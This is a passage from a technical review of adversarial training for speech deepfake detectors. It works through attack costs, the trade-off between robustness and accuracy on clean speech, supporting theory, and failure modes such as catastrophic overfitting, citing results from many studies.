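Developers have long added random noise to training recordings, or filtered and compressed them. This augmentation prepares a detector for ordinary distortion, but random noise is very unlikely to resemble an attack. In the earlier example of a waveform with 64,000 samples, an attack with a budget of 0.001 raised the loss by 0.64. If each sample instead moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the loss typically moves by about 0.0025 in either direction. Random noise would need to be about 250 times as strong for its typical effect to match the attack's. Its amplitude would then be about 0.25, five times that of speech with an RMS of 0.05.

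The same reasoning applies to other kinds of change, such as filtering. Alavi found that training with random filters barely reduced the error that optimised filters caused on the In-the-Wild dataset, because an attacker chooses the worst-case filter and random filters represent only the average case.

Despite the similar name, adversarial training is also unrelated to generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. A generator produces synthetic data, and a discriminator tries to tell it from real data. The developer usually keeps only the generator. Adversarial training involves one network, the detector, which the developer keeps. The attack has no weights of its own and computes each perturbation from the detector's gradients. An experiment can still involve both methods, because some of the fakes in ASVspoof 2019 came from generative adversarial networks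 (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *ASVspoof 2019*).

### Attack steps and computing cost

Ordinary training runs each batch through the network once forwards, to get the loss, and once backwards, to get the gradients. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass. Training on FGSM examples therefore takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and training on ten-step PGD examples takes about eleven times as much. Including the clean recordings in the loss adds one more pass in each direction.

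FGSM takes little compute, but training on it can produce misleading results. The training loss can fall because the detector becomes robust, or because the loss surface bends so that one long step overshoots the harmful perturbations. In the second case, the detector resists FGSM but still fails under PGD. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a detector appears robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to harmful perturbations. Mądry and colleagues mention the shortcomings of one-step training as a reason to use PGD. One-step training is still used as a simple baseline, including in Alavi's 2026 comparison with filter training.

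Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, measured how the number of PGD steps affected error on unperturbed audio. Their detector uses Whisper, a pretrained speech recognition model, and they perturbed only part of its input spectrum. The test set contained 37,854 real recordings and 50,000 fakes made with commercial tools that were absent from training.

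| PGD steps in training | Clean EER (%) | Estimated extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | none |
| 1 | 1.02 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 115% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 220% |

Cui and colleagues attribute the slight rise with one step to the instability of one-step training. The difference of 0.07 points is about 26 real recordings, so it could also be chance variation between training runs. Going from five steps to ten gains even less, about four real recordings, and roughly doubles the added time. The comparison covers only clean error, so it does not show how many steps robustness requires.

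Ten attack steps plus a clean and an adversarial update require twelve pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one, but the estimated training time only slightly more than triples. Loading and preparing audio may account for much of the baseline time. The relative increase in training time is therefore likely to vary with the model and hardware.

Computing the attack update from the same backward pass as the weight update can shorten adversarial training. Alavi does this with a bank of eight filters that persists from batch to batch, so each filter improves gradually as the detector trains. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 6.9 minutes with these filters and 6.7 minutes with random ones. The standard recipe took 4.4 minutes, so most of the added time came from processing a second version of every recording. The speedup depends on sharing filters between recordings,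 because a PGD perturbation made for a single recording would not get its next step until the next epoch.

All this extra work happens during training, and the finished detector scores a recording as quickly as before. Kayhan and Yan argue that adversarial training is impractical for anyone who has to protect a fixed, pretrained detector, and that its benefits often depend on the attacks used in training. They instead clean suspicious recordings before the detector scores them.

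### Clean speech, starting weights and labels

In principle, the min-max objective already covers clean speech, because δ = 0 is always within the budget. A detector that correctly classifies every permitted alteration of a recording also classifies the original correctly. The two aims conflict when the detector cannot satisfy both, and developers then have to decide how much weight to give clean recordings. A common form of the loss is

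total loss = (1 − a) · clean loss + a · adversarial loss

where a lies between 0 and 1. Mądry and colleagues replace every training example with an altered one, which corresponds to a = 1. Cui and colleagues add the two losses with equal weight, as Alavi does for the original and filtered recordings. Kawa and colleagues instead keep one third of the training examples clean.

An altered example can influence an update more than the original even when their losses have equal weights. In the two-number example, the gradient on the altered fake was about six times as large as that on the original, so the altered fake would dominate an update with a = 0.5. A larger training budget usually raises the adversarial loss and so increases this imbalance, even if a stays the same.

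Many developers begin adversarial training with a detector already trained on clean speech. Gradients from a detector with random initial weights are a poor guide to which changes would mislead a competent one, so attacks in the first epochs waste computation. Wu and colleagues trained on clean examples before switching to adversarial ones, and Kawa and colleagues also fine-tuned a clean model. Wu and colleagues say they train on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but their printed algorithm uses only adversarial examples after the switch.

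The labels given to adversarial examples also affect what a model learns. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Speaker Distillation for Countermeasure Model on Automatic Speaker Verification*, made adversarial examples from real recordings and put them in a separate class, alongside the classes for bona fide speech and six spoofing methods. This teaches a model to recognise perturbed speech, whereas standard adversarial training teaches it to give the same answer with and without the perturbation.

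Liao and colleagues also compared adversarial examples computed once before training with examples recomputed before each epoch. On ASVspoof 2021 LA, the clean EER was 5.10% without adversarial examples, 5.05% with fixed ones and 4.59% with recomputed ones. When they used these models to train smaller ones, the fixed examples gave the lower EER, 3.54% compared with 4.76% for the recomputed ones. They did not test the models under attack, so the comparison does not measure how much recomputing improves robustness. There is still a strong general reason to recompute the examples, because once the weights have changed, old examples amount to a transfer attack from an earlier version of the detector. The detector can learn to handle those while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

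Developers must also decide which checkpoint, or saved set of weights, to keep. Error on clean speech and error under attack may be lowest at different epochs, and the best epoch for each may differ between familiar and unfamiliar fakes. In a validation study of 48 training runs, Alavi compared the usual selection rule with one based on spoofing systems absent from training. The second rule selected epoch 1.6 on average, instead of 7.1. On other systems absent from training, it lowered the EER by 9.9 points under a filter attack and by 5.4 points on clean speech. These gains may be partly specific to ASVspoof 5, which supplied the data both for choosing checkpoints and for measuring the result. Still, they are large enough that an unsuitable selection rule can make a comparison between training methods misleading.

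### The first test, in 2020

Wu and colleagues trained two detectors on ASVspoof 2019 LA. One was a SENet, a residual network of the kind Liu and colleagues had attacked the year before, and the other was modelled on VGG, a convolutional network from image recognition. Both took log power spectra as input. For both training and testing, Wu and colleagues used PGD attacks with ten steps of 0.5 and a maximum perturbation of 5, the largest that Liu and colleagues had used. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, before and after adversarial training. In the last row, a mean filter smooths the attacked spectrum before it reaches the detector.

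| Test recordings | SENet before | SENet after | VGG before | VGG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.97 | 99.75 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Attacked | 48.32 | 92.40 | 37.06 | 98.60 |
| Attacked, then smoothed | 82.39 | 93.76 | 93.95 | 99.24 |

Smoothing recovered much of the lost accuracy without retraining. However, Wu and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know about the filter, and the gain could be much smaller against an attack designed to counter it.

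Accuracy is a poor measure here because the classes are unequal. The development part of ASVspoof 2019 LA, which Wu and colleagues used for testing, has 2,548 real and 22,296 spoofed recordings, according to *Spooftral* (2026). A program that always answered "spoofed" would be right 89.7% of the time, and no attack could lower that figure. SENet's accuracy of 92.40% is only slightly higher.

If the test used the whole development set, the class counts also give bounds on how many attacked fakes each detector accepted. Before adversarial training, the attack caused SENet to misclassify about 12,840 recordings. Even if these included all 2,548 real ones, SENet must have accepted at least 46% of the attacked fakes. After training, it made about 1,890 errors, so it accepted at most 8.5% of them. For VGG, the share fell from at least 59% to at most 1.6%. Adversarial training therefore did improve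 the detection of fakes under this attack, despite the class imbalance.

The results for real speech are less certain. SENet made 1,890 errors and could have misclassified up to 74% of the attacked real recordings, while VGG made about 350 and could have misclassified at most 14%. SENet made only about 62 errors on clean speech, so it had not started to reject everything. The accuracies do not show whether the error rate on attacked real speech was high. An EER computed on attacked recordings of both classes would have shown this, though a high rate would matter little if attackers altered only fakes.

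A more serious weakness is that Wu and colleagues tested on the development data, whose fakes come from the same six spoofing systems as the training data. By contrast, 11 of the 13 systems in the evaluation part are new, as Todisco and colleagues explain. Wu and colleagues wanted the training and test distributions to be similar, and left tests on different data for later work. Both detectors were almost perfect on the development data before adversarial training, whereas the similar network in Liu and colleagues' study had a clean EER of 6.1% on the evaluation part. A test with so few errors reveals little about how much adversarial training would increase errors on harder data. Even on the development data, SENet's errors on clean recordings rose from about seven to 62 after adversarial training.

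The robustness result is also narrow because the training and test attacks had the same budget and number of steps. Wu and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the test attack on the trained weights. If they reused the examples made for the original detectors, the accuracies under attack after training measure resistance only to a transfer attack.

The printed pseudocode for PGD adds a further uncertainty. The attack should lower the loss computed with the target label, which is the wrong answer that the attacker wants from the detector. The printed update instead adds the sign of the gradient, which raises that loss, and the next line keeps a step only if the loss has fallen. As printed, the algorithm would reject nearly every step and return the recording unchanged. Since the attack reduced accuracy to 48% and 37%, the program that Wu and colleagues ran must have differed from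 the printed version, most likely by a minus sign in the update.

With that correction, the attack would still be weaker than standard PGD. Once it rejects a step, it computes the same gradient from the same point and rejects the same step again, so it makes no further progress. It also starts only from the original recording, whereas Liu and colleagues tried five random starting points. Ten steps of 0.5 add up to 5, the full budget, so a spectrum entry reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If training and testing both used this version, the detectors were tested against the same fairly weak attack they were trained on.

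### Training on several attacks

Kawa and colleagues trained on several attacks. For each adversarial training example, their method draws an attack at random, with probabilities that depend on the detector's recent loss under each attack, so that more of the training goes to attacks that still succeed. If the probabilities were proportional to the losses, and three attacks had recent losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, the method would draw them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. As the detector learned to resist the third attack, the loss under that attack would fall and the method would draw the other two more often. A fixed schedule could keep training on attacks that the detector already handles well.

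The clearest results are for LCNN, one of three detectors in the study. In the first version of the paper, from December 2022, adversarial training reduced LCNN's average EER under white-box attacks from 78.7% to 12.5%. Its EER on clean speech rose from 2.3% to 8.8%, which the final version, from June 2023, reports more precisely as 2.27% and 8.82%.

After training, the attacks added only 3.7 points to the detector's error, compared with 76.4 points before. Most of the remaining 12.5% error therefore also occurs on clean speech. Unlike in the test by Wu and colleagues, training made the detector substantially worse on clean speech, where its error was almost four times as high as before.

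The value of this trade-off depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the EERs are ordinary error rates and a share q of recordings faces a white-box attack. The detector without adversarial training then has an error rate of 2.3 + 76.4q per cent, and the adversarially trained one 8.8 + 3.7q per cent. If fewer than about 9% of recordings are attacked, the detector without adversarial training makes fewer errors. This calculation is approximate because each EER is measured at a different threshold, while an operator has to choose one. A successful attack may also do far more harm than a false alarm, which would make adversarial training worthwhile at a lower share of attacks.

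### Transfer attacks and the cost of higher clean error

Kawa and colleagues also tested LCNN under transfer attacks in 18 conditions, before and after adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the EER in nine of them. It made the detector worse under the weaker attacks, which had little effect on the original detector, and better under the stronger ones.

The difference in clean error explains this pattern. Suppose a transfer attack raises the untrained detector's EER from 2.3% to 6%. The trained detector's EER is 8.8% on clean speech, so it does worse even if the attack has no effect on it. Adversarial training can lower the EER under attack only when the attack would raise the untrained detector's EER above 8.8%. White-box attacks raise it far above this level, which many transfer attacks don't reach.

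The effect of adversarial training varies in size between conditions, which a simple count of conditions leaves out. If a weak attack barely affects either detector, the adversarially trained one has an EER about 6.5 points higher, roughly the same gap as on clean audio. Under a strong attack, its advantage can be many times larger than that. Adversarial training can therefore still help against transfer attacks, but an operator who keeps the weights secret and mostly faces weak attacks may end up with more errors than without it.

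*D-CAPTCHA++* (Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more favourable result for a system that asks a suspicious caller to perform a task, such as humming a tune, and checks the response with a spoofing detector. The attacker computed perturbations on an LCNN and used them against three other detectors. On average, 32.3% of the perturbed fakes passed the original detectors. Adversarial training with 20 PGD steps reduced this to 6.8%, and training with 40 steps reduced it to 2.3%.

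These success rates count only fakes, so a detector could lower them by rejecting more callers of every kind. Nguyen-Le and colleagues don't report clean error after training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rejecting more genuine callers. They also don't give the perturbation budget used in training. The gain from 40 steps may partly reflect larger perturbations, since more steps let PGD move further from the original recording.

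## Why a larger training budget can cost accuracy on clean speech

In the experiments of Kawa and colleagues, adversarial training almost quadrupled LCNN's error on clean speech. One explanation is that detectors rely partly on very small differences between real and fake speech. A robust detector has to ignore differences that an attacker can reverse, and a larger training budget lets the attacker reverse more of them. On this view, some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Critics reply that an accurate and robust classifier usually exists, but that current training methods and limited data do not produce it. Training can also break down at large budgets, and the resulting loss of accuracy can be mistaken for a trade-off.

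### The argument from faint cues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, developed the argument for image classifiers. Applied to spoofing detectors, it has four premises:

1. Detectors owe part of their accuracy to many faint cues.
2. An attacker within the budget can erase or reverse these cues.
3. A detector that must give the same answer across the whole budget has to stop relying on them.
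4. The cues that remain are less accurate.

If all four hold, clean error rises with the training budget.

Synthetic speech does contain faint cues. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) lists several, including irregular pitch, oversmoothed spectra, degraded phase and faint tones from neural vocoders, the networks that turn spectral features into a waveform. In *GRIDEX*, Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the cues as "subtle, distributed textures", but their data suggest that the traces are not spread evenly. They compared real utterances with copies made by four vocoders, marked the largest 5% of the relative spectral differences and divided each spectrogram into 16 cells. The top three cells held at least half of the marked differences. This shows where the copies deviate from real speech, but not which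 deviations a detector uses.

The success of PGD against undefended detectors supports the second premise. Showing that no equally accurate cue remains is much harder, and most of the dispute is about that.

### A numerical model

A small version of the model that Tsipras and colleagues used shows how a larger training budget can lower accuracy on clean speech. Real and fake recordings are equally common, with y = +1 for real and y = −1 for fake. One strong cue equals y in 95% of recordings and −y in the rest. Each of 100 independent faint cues follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1.

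A single faint cue is right only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average is right 99.87% of the time. On clean recordings, the faint cues together are much more accurate than the strong one.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε moves every faint cue by ε towards the wrong class, which lowers the accuracy of their average to Φ(3 − 10ε), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That accuracy is 97.7% at a budget of 0.1 and 50% at 0.3. The strong cue is always +1 or −1, so a budget below 1 cannot change its sign, and it is still right 95% of the time.

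Suppose the detector must use either the faint cues or the strong one. The two are equally accurate under attack when Φ(3 − 10ε) = 0.95, at a budget of about 0.136. Above that budget, the strong cue is more accurate under attack, but using it lowers clean accuracy from 99.87% to 95%.

A real detector can combine cues, which makes the cost more gradual. For budgets up to 0.3, the most robust rule adds up the evidence according to what it is still worth after the attack:

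score = 2.94 · (strong cue) + 200 · (0.3 − ε) · (average of the faint cues)

Here 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05), and the rule reads only the sign of the strong cue. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Budget | Faint cues alone, attacked | Strong cue alone | Best combination, attacked | Best combination, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87 | 95 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| 0.1 | 97.72 | 95 | 99.19 | 99.93 |
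| 0.2 | 84.13 | 95 | 95.95 | 99.68 |
| 0.25 | 69.15 | 95 | 95.01 | 97.61 |
| 0.3 | 50.00 | 95 | 95.00 | 95.00 |

The sudden loss at 0.136 therefore comes from forcing the detector to use only one of the two groups of cues. With the best combination of both, a budget of 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points, although it makes the small clean error six times as large. Most of the loss comes between 0.2 and 0.3, where the faint cues become useless under attack. Real cues vary in strength, so a real detector would probably lose them at many different budgets.

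Tsipras and colleagues also prove a limit for every detector, linear or not, once the budget reaches twice the mean of the faint cues, or 0.6 here. If a detector's clean error is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ. A detector with 99% clean accuracy is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack.

The strong cue is wrong on 5% of recordings, so a detector with only 1% error must follow the faint cues on at least four fifths of those. A budget of 0.6 lets the attacker shift the mean of every faint cue from 0.3 to −0.3. A real recording with a correct strong cue then looks exactly like a fake with a misleading one. Under this attack, the detector therefore gets at most a fifth of the recordings with a correct strong cue right, which is 19% of all recordings. More training data cannot raise this limit, because it follows from the distribution of the cues.

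### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

attacked error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that a permitted perturbation can push across its decision boundary. In the numerical model with a budget of 0.1, the faint cues alone have an attacked error of about 2.3%, of which only 0.13 percentage points is clean error and the rest is boundary error. The strong cue's 5% attacked error is all clean error.

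For a fixed detector, boundary error stays the same or grows as the budget increases. Training at a larger budget therefore more strongly favors moving the boundary away from the recordings, even if this misclassifies some of them.

The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, TRADES, has a separate loss term for each part:

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [ Loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max Loss(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all permitted δ ]

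Here f(x) is the model's prediction. The first term is lower when the model classifies clean inputs correctly. The second compares the predictions before and after the attack without using the true label, so a wrong prediction that the attack doesn't change adds nothing to it. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. With a very large weight, the model can minimise the loss by giving every input the same answer.

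Zhang and colleagues varied this weight on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the training budget fixed at 0.031. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this budget is about 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range. The loss in clean accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task, and a developer can change it by adjusting the weight, without changing the budget.

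A larger budget can also lower clean accuracy while adding very little robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares an image classifier with a version whose training budget rose to 10/255 late in training. The increase lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% but raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

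### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute the premise that the remaining cues must be less accurate. They call two classes r-separated if every member of one is at least 2r away from every member of the other. If an attacker moves a recording by less than r, it is still less than r from its original and more than r from anything in the other class. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class is therefore right on every recording, attacked or not.

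They measured these distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. After excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images, they found that the closest pairs in every dataset were at least three times the usual budget apart. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in these tasks. The model of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet the condition because its normal distributions overlap.

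The theorem is sound, but separation between real and fake recordings in a dataset is weak evidence that the classes are separated among all possible inputs. In the numerical model, no detector can exceed 95% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.3. Yet in a sample of 30,000 real and 30,000 fake recordings, even the closest real and fake recordings would differ by about 2 in at least one cue, more than three times the distance of 0.6 that the theorem requires. Two recordings are close only if they agree on all 100 cues, which almost never happens, so the classes look well separated even though they overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy over the whole distribution. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) similarly points out that r-separation only covers the area around each sample.

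Their training experiments are better evidence that current methods are partly responsible for the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. The network could fit both clean and attacked versions of the training images but failed to generalise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised clean test accuracy to 85.2% and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. This gain closed less than a fifth of the gap to ordinary training, which reached 93.8%.

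Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, also attribute part of the lost accuracy to training. They find that models have difficulty learning certain features during adversarial training and that guidance from a model trained on clean data can help.

### A real utterance and its vocoder copy

Spoofing detection is a hard test of the separation argument. Wang and Yamagishi (2022), in *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created*, made fakes by passing real utterances through neural vocoders. Each fake has the same words, voice and timing as the original but the opposite label, so the two classes are very close together.

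In *APNet* (2023), listeners rated the naturalness of such copies, made with the vocoder HiFi-GAN, at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the original speech. The waveforms still differed considerably, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.5 dB. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, the difference has an RMS of 0.021, so at least one sample must differ by at least that much. Kawa and colleagues' largest waveform budget, 0.001, requires a distance of only 0.002 for separation, so even these recordings, which sound nearly identical, are more than ten times as far apart as they need to be.

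On this evidence, the drop in clean accuracy that Kawa and colleagues measured need not come from overlap between real and fake speech. But much of the waveform distance may come from phase, the alignment of the sound's component waves, which can change with little effect on what people hear. In *FlowTSE* (2025), giving a vocoder phase information improved the waveform match from −25.6 to 10.8 dB, while a standard intelligibility score stayed the same. The theorem also assumes that the classifier has access to every possible recording. A new utterance is far from all the training recordings, real or fake, so distance alone is little help in classifying it.

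The spectrum leaves less room for perturbation than the waveform does. The log spectra of the HiFi-GAN copies differed from the originals by 3.2 dB (root mean square). If these differences follow a normal distribution and the budgets of Liu and colleagues are also in decibels, an attacker who has the original could make about 2% of the copy's spectral values match it exactly with a budget of 0.1, 24% with a budget of 1 and 88% with a budget of 5. The two recordings might still count as separated at the largest budget, but only because a few values differ by more than 10 dB, twice that budget.

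Neural codecs, which compress speech into tokens and rebuild the waveform, can remove the separation between real and spoofed speech entirely. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (Xiao, Lux and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same decoder may produce both a compressed recording of a real person and a synthetic voice. Some developers use codec copies as training fakes and label them as spoofed. Others, as in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), keep the recording's original label. If training follows one convention and testing the other, the same waveform has two labels, so the distance between the classes is zero.

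In tests by Xiao and colleagues, an XLSR-AASIST detector had an EER of 10.7% on ordinary real speech and codec-based fakes, and 22.1% when the real speech had also passed through a codec. Adding training copies made with one codec, DAC, lowered the 22.1% EER by 8.7 points when the copies were labelled bona fide and raised it by 8.5 points when they were labelled spoofed. These tests involved no attacker, so a developer should decide how to label codec-processed speech before attributing such errors to the perturbation budget.

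### Theory from 2026

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, support the view that the loss of clean accuracy depends on how flexible the classifier is. They compare the best decision boundary on clean data with the best one under attack, allowing boundaries of any shape. For small budgets ε, the best boundary under attack lies within a distance proportional to ε of the clean boundary if the clean boundary is smooth, and proportional to √ε if it has corners. An inflexible model may have to move its boundary much further.

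The bound limits how far the boundary moves but doesn't limit how many inputs an attacker can push across it. In the numerical model, a detector that uses only the faint cues has the same best boundary with and without an attack, but its error under attack still reaches 50% at a budget of 0.3. The finite-data version of the theorem also requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples for an input of d numbers. With ε = 0.1 and only 100 numbers, that is 10^150. The result therefore shows what an ideal classifier could do and gives no practical guarantee for audio.

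*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) comes closer to the original trade-off and also covers flexible classifiers. It analyses how fast clean error and error under attack can fall as the training set grows, in the worst case over a broad family of distributions. For a certain range of attack sizes, no classifier can reach the best possible rate for both. Accepting slightly more clean error reduces the error that the attack adds, but only up to a point. Speech may be easier than this worst case, but the result means that a better training algorithm cannot always remove the conflict.

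### When training fails to converge

Clean error may be high at a large budget because training failed. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* that adversarial training on MNIST stopped working at budgets above about 0.35. The loss stayed high even on the training images, and changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference. A spoofing detector whose training failed in this way might give every recording nearly the same score. Its clean EER would then be close to 50%, even though a good detector might still be possible at that budget.

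The remedy was to start from a network already trained at a smaller budget. Shaeiri and colleagues took weights trained at a budget of 0.3 and trained them for five more epochs at 0.4. Gradually raising the budget during training worked about equally well. The table gives accuracies in per cent and the CIFAR-10 budgets in units of 1/255.

| Dataset and training budget | Clean | Attacked at the smaller budget | Attacked at the larger budget |
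|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 only | 98 | 91 (at 0.3) | 15 (at 0.4) |
| MNIST, 0.3 then 0.4 | 98 | 94 (at 0.3) | 90 (at 0.4) |
| CIFAR-10, 8 only | 87 | 53 (at 8) | 18 (at 16) |
| CIFAR-10, 8 then 16 | 75 | 56 (at 8) | 32 (at 16) |
| CIFAR-10, 8 then 32 | 33 | 28 (at 8) | 24 (at 16) |

On MNIST, the larger budget did not reduce clean accuracy once training converged, so the earlier failure did not come from a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured a smallest distance between classes of 0.737, and the budget of 0.4 exceeds half of that. Their theorem therefore no longer guarantees a perfect classifier, but only the closest pairs of images from different classes cause a problem.

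On CIFAR-10, by contrast, clean accuracy fell from 87% to 75% and then to 33%, even with the better starting weights. Some of that loss may come from the second stage, which lasted only five epochs and did not use the usual data augmentation. The starting weights therefore explain some failures at large budgets but not every loss of clean accuracy.

Shaeiri and colleagues found that starting from the weights of a model trained on clean data did not solve the problem, and Wu and colleagues and Kawa and colleagues both started from such weights in their work on speech. A sweep over training budgets that starts every run from a clean model may therefore overstate how much the largest budgets reduce accuracy on clean speech. Reporting the error under attack on the training recordings would help to distinguish a failure to fit the training objective, where this error is high, from poor generalisation,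 where it is low but the test error is high.

Theory also supports distinct stages as perturbations grow. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) derives three for a simplified two-layer image model: learning resembles clean training when perturbations are small, collapses to a simpler linear form when they are larger, and fails when they grow larger still.

### When the detector learns to recognise its own training attack

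In one-step adversarial training, clean accuracy can instead rise as robustness disappears, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports an example in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training loss did not reveal the failure because the classifier still resisted FGSM.

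Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* how a network can classify FGSM examples correctly without becoming robust. FGSM computes each perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can reveal the label. They found class-specific patterns in the perturbations from collapsed models, and a network can learn to classify the examples by these patterns. A spoofing detector could likewise learn one pattern for altered fake speech and another for altered real speech.

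With a budget of 16/255, the most robust checkpoint in one of their runs had 54.7% clean accuracy and 26.0% accuracy under PGD. By the end of training, clean accuracy had risen to 80.8% and accuracy under FGSM was 76.6%, but accuracy under PGD had fallen to zero. The collapsed model looks much better if it is judged only by clean accuracy and FGSM. A study that used one-step training at several budgets could therefore credit the larger budgets with a gain in clean accuracy that came from such a collapse.

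*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes remedies that need less compute than multi-step training, such as starting FGSM from random noise that extends beyond the budget. Pan keeps a running average of the weights and returns to it whenever accuracy under PGD drops on validation data. Combined with a modified loss, this prevented collapse in every run. The validation attack needs enough steps, because during the collapse accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack broke the model.

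### When small perturbations improve clean accuracy

Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy without any collapse. It then acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Tsipras and colleagues saw this when they trained image classifiers on few examples, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added data, and with the full training sets, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

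In a linear detector, the same mechanism can produce both effects. Suppose a cue has unit variance and no relation to the label. In a training set of 100 recordings, its apparent mean will typically be about 0.1 in one direction or the other, by chance. An attack with a budget of ε removes ε from the apparent mean of every cue, so the detector gains nothing from cues whose apparent mean is smaller than ε. A budget of 0.2 would eliminate about 95% of the useless cues and keep most cues with a true mean of 0.3.

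With 10,000 recordings, useless cues typically appear to have a mean of 0.01, and a budget of 0.02 is enough to eliminate most of them. A budget of 0.2 would now mainly weaken useful cues. The best budget for clean accuracy should therefore be small and shrink as the training set grows. Outside speech, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports better performance on clean recordings at a well-chosen budget.

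Adversarial training can do little to lower clean error on ASVspoof 2019, where spoofing detectors' error is already close to zero. There is more room for improvement on unfamiliar recordings. More training data from the same source does not expose cues that work only on that source, but adversarial perturbations may suppress those cues if they are faint. The same training budget could then raise clean error on familiar data and lower it on new data.

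## Training only on high-frequency perturbations

A developer can choose which parts of the input to perturb during training, as well as how much to perturb them. In *I Can Hear You*, Zhang and colleagues introduce frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), which perturbs only frequencies from 4 to 8 kHz. They argue that detectors rely heavily on high frequencies, which an attacker can alter with little effect on what people hear. Perturbing only this range should then protect the vulnerable high-frequency cues while preserving the lower-frequency ones. In their tests on the RawNet3 detector, F-SAT improved robustness and kept clean accuracy high, while adversarial training on the waveform made both worse.

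### Which frequencies detectors rely on

Zhang and colleagues removed the low frequencies from test recordings with a high-pass filter and gradually raised its cutoff. They tested RawNet3, which processes the waveform with learned filters. Its accuracy on real speech fell markedly only once the cutoff reached 4 kHz, and its accuracy on fakes only once it reached 6 kHz. They conclude that the detector often bases its decisions on high frequencies.

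Synthetic speech plausibly has more flaws at high frequencies. Many neural vocoders build the waveform from a mel spectrogram, which divides high frequencies into wider bands than low ones and so gives the vocoder less detail there. People can hear sounds between 4 and 8 kHz, including much of the hiss of an "s", so Zhang and colleagues overstate their case when they call high-frequency features imperceptible to humans. But traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies below 4 kHz and callers still understand each other, so an attacker can change a good deal in this band without making the words hard to understand.

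The filtering experiment is weak evidence because accuracy on one class can stay high when a detector gives everything the same label. If a detector labels any unusual recording as fake, removing everything below 5 kHz would make its accuracy on real speech collapse and leave its accuracy on fakes near 100%, even though it could no longer tell them apart. RawNet3's results between 4 and 6 kHz fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues instead infer that the cues to fake speech lie at higher frequencies than the cues to real speech. The EER at each cutoff would help decide between the two explanations.

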